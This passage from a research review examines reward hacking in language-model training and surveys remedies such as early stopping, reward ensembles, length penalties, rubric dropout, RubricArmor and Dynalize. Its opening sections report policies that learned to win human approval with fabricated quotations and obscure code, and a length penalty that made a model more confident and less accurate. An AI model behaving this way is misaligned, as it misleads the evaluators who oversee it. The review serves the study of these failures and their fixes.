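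In the reading task, a small Llama model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers. It chose one and wrote an argument for it. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could consult the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a small coding model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own tests if they wished.

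The researchers trained two policies for the reading task. One used a reward model that had learned from human judgements of similar arguments, and the other used a reward model that had learned from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was whether a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then evaluated the models' output on 250 questions for each task, without knowing whether it came from before or after training:

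| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got right can't explain the results in that column.

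Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often poor. Some, for example, began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. When one question asked what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, the model supported the wrong answer with made-up quotations full of economic statistics. One evaluator agreed with that answer and cited the statistics as the reason.

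The trained model's programs were harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so evaluators relied more on running tests. One program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its clearer structure let the evaluator find the mistake.

Wen and colleagues checked several other explanations. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so the errors weren't due to less effort. Error rates rose for at least 71% of evaluators in each of the three cases, which means the result didn't depend on a few gullible people. The most informative check was a further training run that rewarded actual correctness. It made the models more accurate, and evaluators accepted far fewer wrong outputs than they did after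 training with a reward that imitated human approval. This suggests that the reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

A passage of 5,000 tokens takes most people about 15 minutes to read, so evaluators with three minutes had to rely heavily on the model's argument. With more time they would probably have caught more of the errors, but the study didn't test this. The time limits are realistic in one respect, since people who vote on chatbot answers rarely spend long checking them.

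Kirchner's human checkers had even less time, yet they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Unlike Wen's policies, the helpful prover lost reward when a convincing solution was wrong. This was possible because the training data included the right answers. The verifier also kept training on solutions written to fool it. A reward for understanding therefore needs a way to check what is true, which is harder for an essay than for arithmetic.

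### Testing what readers learn

A comprehension test with an answer key checks both clarity and accuracy, because readers give wrong answers if the text is unclear or false. *KnowledgeGain* (2026) applies this to science news. Readers answer questions from what they already know, read the article, and then answer the same questions again without looking back at it. The score is how much their answers improve.

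If a cook answers 3 of 10 questions correctly before reading an article and 7 afterwards, she has gained 4. An engineer who goes from 9 to 10 has gained only 1, although he knows more at the end. Rewarding the gain, like the subtraction in the Summary Loop, avoids giving a text credit for what its readers already knew. The same article can therefore score high with one audience and close to zero with another, as one would expect, since clarity depends on the reader.

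The questions come from claims in the source, and the researchers check in advance that each question has one clear answer. This makes the test good at measuring whether an article conveys particular facts. But a list of those facts could earn a high score without explaining how they fit together, and the reward would encourage a policy that could predict the questions to write such a list. The test also doesn't measure whether anyone would choose to read the article.

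Human tests of this kind can be run on a large scale, but usually only after training. *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025) describes a system in which Google's Gemini models simplified texts and scored the results. The system refined itself against these automatic scores for 824 rounds, until the scores stopped improving. The researchers tested readers only afterwards, in a randomised experiment in which 4,563 people answered multiple-choice questions about either an original text or its simplified version.

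On a scale from −2 to 2, people who read the simplified versions were 0.24 points more confident in their answers and found the task 0.33 points easier. Both effects are small but well outside the margin of error. Confidence alone is weak evidence, because people in Wen's experiment became confident in wrong answers. But the researchers also measured accuracy, which tended to improve more on questions that few people had answered correctly with the original text. The results also held for participants who could not look at the text while answering, so the benefit didn't come only from simplified texts being easier to search.

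This design protects the human test from being gamed, because the system was optimised using automatic scores alone. People's answers were used only to check whether the optimisation had worked.

### How well do simulated readers match real ones?

Using a comprehension test in training requires simulated readers, and a language model is a poor substitute for someone who knows little about a subject. Suppose the policy writes two answers for the cook, one of which defines "kilopascal". The real cook gets all five test questions right after reading the answer with the definition, and three after reading the other. A language model told to act as the cook can draw on the definition from its training data, so it gets all five right both times. The two answers get the same reward, so comparing them doesn't train the policy to define its terms. If the reward also penalises length, training favours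 the answer without the definition.

A language model told to read like a child can still understand more than a child would. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) uses more than 71,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6, who took reading tests based on 156 texts. Leading language models told to act as pupils easily answered vocabulary and inference questions that many of the children got wrong. Setting explicit limits on what the simulated pupil could know brought its results closer to the children's but did not close the gap.

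To simulate a reader, the model reads an article, writes a short note of what a reader might remember, and then answers questions from the note alone or replies that it doesn't know. *KnowledgeGain* bases its mix of simulated readers on groups found among the participants in its human study. This is a sensible precaution, but as with readability formulas, simulated readers that match people on existing articles may not match them on what a policy writes during training.

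Matching people's average score isn't enough either. *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?* (2025) uses the Rasch model, a standard method in educational testing, to compare language models with average pupils in each grade. The Rasch model has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a reader's ability and a question's difficulty in place of the scores of two texts. A reader whose ability equals a question's difficulty gets it right half the time, and one whose ability is a point higher gets it right 73% of the time. This puts language models and pupils on one scale, but it assumes that the same questions are hard for both. The Norwegian data suggest otherwise. A simulated pupil could get the same 60% as a real one while missing different questions, and a policy trained on its answers would then learn to explain the wrong things.

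Real readers can also make mistakes because of false beliefs. The cook may believe that turning up the flame makes boiling water hotter, and answer several questions wrongly as a result. The simulated learners in *Evaluating Adaptive Personalization of Educational Readings with Simulated Learners* (2026) therefore start with particular misconceptions. A program chooses each answer from a record of what the learner has mastered, misunderstood and remembered from the text, instead of letting the language model answer freely. With a simulated cook like this, an explanation would earn credit for correcting the belief about the flame, but only if the designer knew that cooks tend to hold it.

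## Which remedies work, and how can that be tested?

Simulated readers are proxies too, and a policy can learn to exploit them. Proposed remedies range from stopping training earlier to having a second model look for new faults as training proceeds. In nearly every case, a language model judged whether the remedy had worked, so the strength of the evidence depends on which model was the judge and what it compared.

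### Stopping early and staying close

The easiest remedy is to stop training before quality falls and keep the best version of the model so far. To find that version, a developer needs a measure of quality that plays no part in training. For *Rubric Dropout*, researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to the 1,000 prompts of HealthBench-Hard. The score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% from step 400 to step 600, while the score from GPT-4o-mini for the same answers kept rising, to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the score from Claude fell about 22 points from its peak.

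Claude costs at least 20 times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is affordable for occasional checks but expensive for grading every training response. Stopping early can't undo faults the policy learned before it reached its best score.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty had little effect beyond that of stopping training early, and its coefficient $\beta$ is hard to set. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that the penalty's effect depends on the scale of the reward. Doubling every score has the same effect on the policy as halving $\beta$, even though the reward model's ranking of answers doesn't change. They also cite research in which the best $\beta$ depended on how reliable the feedback was.

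The penalty can fail altogether when a reward model makes rare but very large errors. Suppose the starting model produces a response with a probability of one in a million, and the reward model scores it 5 points too high. Raising its probability to one in a hundred adds 0.05 to the average reward. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty for that change is only about 0.008.

### Averaging several reward models

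If one reward model overrates a response by accident, others may not, so averaging several scores should cancel some of the errors. How much it cancels depends on how many errors the models share. In the toy model of quality plus bias, let part of the bias be common to all the reward models and let the rest be independent. For an average of $k$ models, the variance of the bias is

$$\mathrm{Var}(B_{\text{shared}}) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(B_{\text{own}})}{k}$$

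Only the second term shrinks as the number of models grows. The table shows the gain in quality from picking the best of 16 responses, with a total bias variance of 1 for each model:

| Reward models averaged | All bias independent | Half the bias variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.58 | 1.39 |
| 16 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| No limit | 1.77 | 1.44 |

When reward models share half their error variance, averaging four of them provides most of the possible benefit. Training makes the shared error more harmful than the table suggests, because a policy can learn to produce text that all the models overrate. Using the lowest score instead of the average wouldn't help with such text, since every score is too high.

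Reward models often share errors because they learn from the same human choices. All four reward models in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues had trained on a dataset in which people tended to choose answers with lists, so averaging the four would preserve that preference. Lamparth and colleagues describe a consistent finding from an experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues (2024). A language model preferred responses chosen by several reward models together to those chosen by a single one, but shared faults persisted, including overlong summaries. Models from different families may share fewer errors, but combining them can't remove a bias that comes from the raters. Each added model also requires more computation, because it needs its own training and must score every response.

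### When a remedy moves the problem

A more direct remedy targets a known bias. If a reward model favours long answers, a developer can subtract points for length. Lamparth and colleagues tested what else changes when a policy trains with such a penalty. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.2 3B Instruct against Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with 8 billion parameters, on general prompts. A response of $n$ tokens received

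$$\tilde{r}(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

With $\lambda$ at 8, an answer of 200 tokens loses 16 points and one of 150 tokens loses 12. Cutting those 50 tokens therefore raises the total reward as long as the reward model's score drops by less than 4 points. The researchers trained for 600 steps with $\lambda$ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value and a KL penalty throughout.

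| Measure | Before training | No length penalty | $\lambda$ = 4 | $\lambda$ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
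| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The stronger penalty shortened responses by a sixth, as intended, but accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points and the model became slightly more confident. The multiple-choice test showed no damage. Training without the penalty did not change accuracy or confidence, so the penalty caused both changes.

Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the pressure to write long answers became pressure to sound confident. Reward models often give lower scores to answers that express doubt, and leaving out the doubt also saves tokens. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't test whether the reward model in this experiment favoured the more confident answers. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but only 4 of those points came from higher confidence. The other 15 came from lower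 accuracy, which a shift towards confident wording doesn't explain.

A language model graded the trivia answers against the correct ones, so the fall in accuracy doesn't depend on the grader's preferences. The size of the fall is uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy with the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the experiment covers only one policy and one reward model.

A developer who used this penalty to remove padding could easily count it a success, since the answers are shorter and the multiple-choice scores hold up. To describe such cases, Lamparth and colleagues classify a remedy by what happens to true quality and to irrelevant traits that it didn't target:

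| True quality | No other irrelevant trait changes | Another irrelevant trait changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Suppose a length penalty removes the history of the barometer from the model's answer to the cook. If nothing else changes and she finds the answer more useful, the remedy succeeds. If the answer improves but also starts to flatter her, the result is a contaminated success. A test of overall quality would show only the improvement. If the policy also cuts the explanation of air pressure, so that she can no longer follow the answer, the remedy has overcorrected. The trivia experiment counts as harmful substitution because confidence rose while accuracy fell.

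### Why a fixed test set is not enough

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score calculated on such a set can distinguish a success from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if developers know the true quality of every response.

The outcome of training depends on the starting model as well as the reward. Training with a KL penalty reweights what the starting model would write, so two starting models can end up writing very different responses under the same reward.

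The proof keeps the reward model, the remedy and the test set the same and changes only the starting model. It uses a simplified setting in which traits have normal distributions and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing the weight on length then shifts every other trait according to its covariance with length in the starting model's writing. For example, let the reward model give one point per unit of length, let $\beta$ be 1, and let every trait have a variance of 1. The remedy shortens responses by one unit, with these side effects:

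| Starting model | Covariance of length with quality | Covariance of length with confidence | Change in quality | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| B | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Contaminated success |
| C | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Harmful substitution |
| D | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Overcorrection |

Model C's longer responses tend to be better and more hesitant. When longer responses no longer receive more reward for their length, model C writes worse and more confident responses. The test results are identical in all four cases because the test set contains none of these models' writing. Adding more responses or categories to the set doesn't help.

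The proof doesn't cover a test set of the starting model's own responses, which would contain the missing covariances. But a developer could learn little from such a sample about a policy that has learned to write things the starting model almost never wrote. The developer needs to measure quality and the other traits in the trained policy's responses. A second theorem, which follows almost directly from the definitions, shows that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome.

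### What published remedies leave out

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies, none of which had enough evidence to confirm that it worked. Five had at least one result in which quality fell, though for two of these the result came from the survey team's own tests. Another twelve improved the trained policy's measured quality, but their developers didn't check enough other traits to rule out a substitution. The remaining thirteen had no measurement that isolated the remedy's effect on quality.

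One of the five is the length term that Park and colleagues added to DPO. On Reddit summaries at one KL setting, the term lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. On dialogues, Lamparth and colleagues found no reliable change in quality between runs with the same KL setting, and they note that the headline gains come from comparing runs with different settings.

They also retested two corrections for length bias by having five reward models each pick the best of 64 responses. One correction estimates how scores rise with length across a whole set of responses and subtracts that trend. It cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but among responses to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The chosen responses became worse for two reward models and better for two others, according to an automatic judge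 with a correction for length.

The two correlations differ because the first mixes responses to different prompts, and a question about tax law needs a longer answer than one about boiling eggs. Best-of-$n$ sampling and GRPO compare only answers to the same prompt, so only the second correlation affects the policy.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues developed the other remedy, a correction for padding. It improved the chosen responses for four of the five reward models but made them worse for the fifth, where the win rate was 46.2%. Fein and Lamparth also worked on this test, so a repeat by an independent team would be valuable.

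Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing any remedy as follows:

1. Use the corrected reward for a short training run or best-of-$n$ sampling, and compare the results with those from the original reward.
2. Measure quality with a judge that doesn't share the reward's criteria.
3. Track at least length, confidence and sycophancy (agreeing with users regardless of the facts) in what the policy itself writes.
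4. Report how widely the reward scores spread before and after the correction, because a change of scale alters the effect of the KL penalty.
5. Repeat the test with at least two starting models from different families.

If removing a bias lowers quality, the developer can try removing only part of it. If removing half improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If no amount helps, the supposed bias probably carried useful information, as length sometimes does. Passing the test shows only that optimization pressure did not shift to another tracked trait. For writing, the tracked traits should also include formatting, verbal habits and variety across many responses.

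Even an experiment with two starting models, two rewards and four seeds would require 16 short training runs. Best-of-$n$ sampling avoids the training but optimizes for the reward in a different way, so it is better as a first check.

### Hiding part of the rubric

A policy that finds an easy way to satisfy one criterion of a rubric earns the same points for it at every step. The method in *Rubric Dropout* makes those points less dependable by ignoring a random part of the rubric each time. With $m_j$ equal to 1 for a criterion that the program keeps and 0 for one that it drops, the reward is

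$$\tilde{r} = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

where $w_j$ is the criterion's weight and $c_j$ the judge's verdict. The program drops about 30% or 50% of the criteria but always keeps at least three. Every response to the same prompt loses the same criteria, since otherwise a response could win its group by facing an easier rubric. The judge still marks all the criteria in one call, so the method costs almost nothing.

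In the earlier example, the cook's padded answer scored 1.00 because the judge missed its unsupported claim, while the short answer scored 0.86 because it didn't define its terms. If the program drops the criterion for defining terms, both answers score 1.00. If it drops any of the other three, the padded answer still scores higher. Dropout therefore removes the padded answer's advantage only sometimes, and it doesn't correct the judge's mistake. Over many steps, the responses' average advantages stay in the same proportions. Dropout mainly adds noise, particularly for responses whose advantage depends on one criterion. The researchers call their explanation of why dropout helps an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

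They trained three sizes of Qwen model on medical and science rubrics and tested them on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. Claude graded the answers. "Late" in the table means the average from step 400 to step 600:

| Model and subject | No dropout: best | No dropout: late | 50% dropout: best | 50% dropout: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 31.2 | 28.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 69.8 | 57.4 |
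| 4B, medicine | 27.9 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 63.4 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.8 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

The abstract reports gains of up to 3% in medicine and 7% in science, which are percentage-point differences between scores late in training. If both runs stop at their best points, dropout adds at most 2.3 points. In every row, stopping the run without dropout at its best point gives a higher score than letting the run with dropout continue. Dropout slows the decline, which is most useful to a developer who has no reliable way to tell when to stop.

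A rubric may also state the same requirement three times in different words. If the program drops each criterion independently half the time, all three disappear together in only one of every eight steps on average. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. According to the paper, this improves Claude's scores further.

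Claude graded with the benchmarks' own rubrics, so its scores can't reveal padding or false statements that no criterion covers. Graders in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues noticed these kinds of fault once they stopped using the rubric. None of the tasks involved stories or essays.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Missing criteria call for a different remedy. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, describe a system called RubricArmor that looks for gaps in a rubric before any policy trains on it. It works in rounds:

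1. An attacker, itself a language model, writes a response that should satisfy every criterion but still has a serious fault.
2. A judge checks that the response gets full marks, and a second judge confirms that the fault is real and substantially lowers quality.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it catches the fault.
4. The system accepts the revision only if the faulty response now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact.

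One of the paper's examples is a question about the capital of France, with a rubric that checks only whether the answer names Paris. A response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks until the system adds a check for the false statement. The process ends after seven rounds, or earlier if three in a row produce no accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of paired responses with known preferences, covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, code, safety and chat. A judge using RubricArmor's rubrics gave the preferred response the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. Without the instruction to search for exploitable gaps, RubricArmor scored 72.8%, so that search seems to account for much of the improvement.

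These pairs are another fixed test set, so they can't show what a policy would learn to write. Yang and colleagues provide more relevant evidence by also training three policy models, and they report that RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons.

For writing, RubricArmor's main limitation is that the attacker must come up with a fault and the second judge must rate it as serious. A single goblin metaphor doesn't lower an answer's quality much, so the system would probably reject it as an attack. All the agents except the judge that marks the rubric use the same language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so they may miss the same faults. If each agent needed one call per round, seven full rounds before training would take about 40 calls per prompt, or 800,000 for 20,000 prompts.

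### Writing penalties during training

Some faults appear only once a policy has started to exploit its reward. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, address this with a method called Dynalize, which keeps the reward model and adds penalties as new faults emerge. The reward at training step $t$ is

$$r_t(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda \sum_{j \in \mathcal{B}_t} h_j(x,y)$$

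Here $\mathcal{B}_t$ is the current list of penalties, and $h_j$ is 1 if a judge finds fault $j$ in the response and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5. A story that scores 12 but has three listed faults receives 10.5, so it loses to a story that scores 11 and has none.

Every five steps, the large language model GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent responses, two for each of 16 prompts. The responses are labelled to show which scored above their group's average, and GLM looks for faults that the reward model seems to score highly. It can propose a penalty only if it finds the fault under at least two prompts, and a second check discards penalties that repeat existing ones. The system adds at most one penalty each time and removes those that no longer apply to any sampled response.

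For creative writing, the policy was a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and the reward came from a LitBench model trained on readers' votes. After 200 training steps with this reward alone, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The policy reasoned before writing each story, and the share of its reasoning traces that mentioned the Reddit forum where the prompts came from rose from 1% to 59%, although the reward model never scored the reasoning.

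The policy with Dynalize trained on the same prompts. GLM's penalties for it covered faults such as dialogue that goes in circles while trying to sound profound, powers that grow to a cosmic scale, and overlong sentimental endings. The researchers evaluated both policies on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where a judge marks 96 stories on 22 criteria:

| Training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score | Reward model's score, late in training |
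|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

Dynalize finished 5.7 points ahead of the other policy. Keeping the other policy's best version would have closed 4.1 points of that gap without any penalties. Dynalize leads by 3.2 points when the two policies' best scores are compared, which is fairer.

Unlike scorers that read a single response, Dynalize can detect a verbal habit, because GLM reads many responses together. In a second task, where the policy replied to people in counselling, the share of replies beginning with "Okay" rose to about 60% under the reward model alone. With Dynalize, the share rose in the same way until a penalty covered the habit and began to discourage it. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge that one "Okay" is harmless, but the formula deducts half a point for every reply that opens this way. A penalty based on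 how often the phrase occurred across many replies would allow occasional use.

Repairing the reward model instead of adding penalties didn't solve the problem. The researchers retrained it on its original 30,000 examples plus about 15,000 pairs of counselling replies in which only one reply had a listed fault. Its accuracy on test pairs hardly changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. The new policy's benchmark score still rose and then fell while its reward kept increasing, and GLM found mostly different faults. Lamparth and colleagues would expect this when a correction removes known biases but leaves the pressure to exploit the reward.

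Over 200 steps, GLM reads about 1,300 responses in the background, so it doesn't delay training. The judge that applies the penalties has to read all 102,400 responses, so Baldo and colleagues use a smaller model and have it check every penalty in one pass.

### What human readers would add

GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties for the story-writing policy and also marked the policy's stories on the benchmark. Some of Dynalize's advantage may therefore come from teaching the policy to avoid what GLM marks down. For the counselling task, two other language models marked the same conversations, and both also favoured Dynalize. The paper reports no such check for the stories, and no human readers judged either task.

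The LitBench reward model and GLM rank the two policies in opposite order. Late in training, the reward model scored stories from training without penalties 1.26 points higher on average than stories from Dynalize. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that gap means readers would choose the higher-scored story about 78% of the time. The reward model is probably wrong, because a policy had trained hard against it and nearly all the resulting stories mentioned something galactic. But the reward model learned from real readers, and GLM's marks can't show whether those readers would also dislike the sentimental endings.

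A useful human test would compare Dynalize with the best version of the policy trained without penalties, since comparing final versions would mostly measure the benefit of stopping early. Readers would see the stories in random order without knowing which policy wrote them. Some should read ten stories by each policy before choosing between them, because readers can't tell from one story that the others are also about galaxies. EQ-Bench scores each story separately, so it may understate the benefit of ending such repetition.

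The number of comparisons a test needs depends on the size of the difference it has to detect. If readers truly prefer one policy's stories 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If they prefer them 55% of the time, the test needs about 800. With 1,000-word stories, 200 comparisons take roughly 27 hours of reading and 800 take roughly 110, which is manageable for a final test.

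Lamparth and colleagues cite a study in which three psychiatrists rated the same responses with a shared rubric and agreed only weakly. Interviews showed that much of the disagreement came from different clinical approaches. If a remedy improved responses by one standard and made them worse by another, averaging such ratings would hide this, so a human test should also report how each reader, or each kind of reader, chose.
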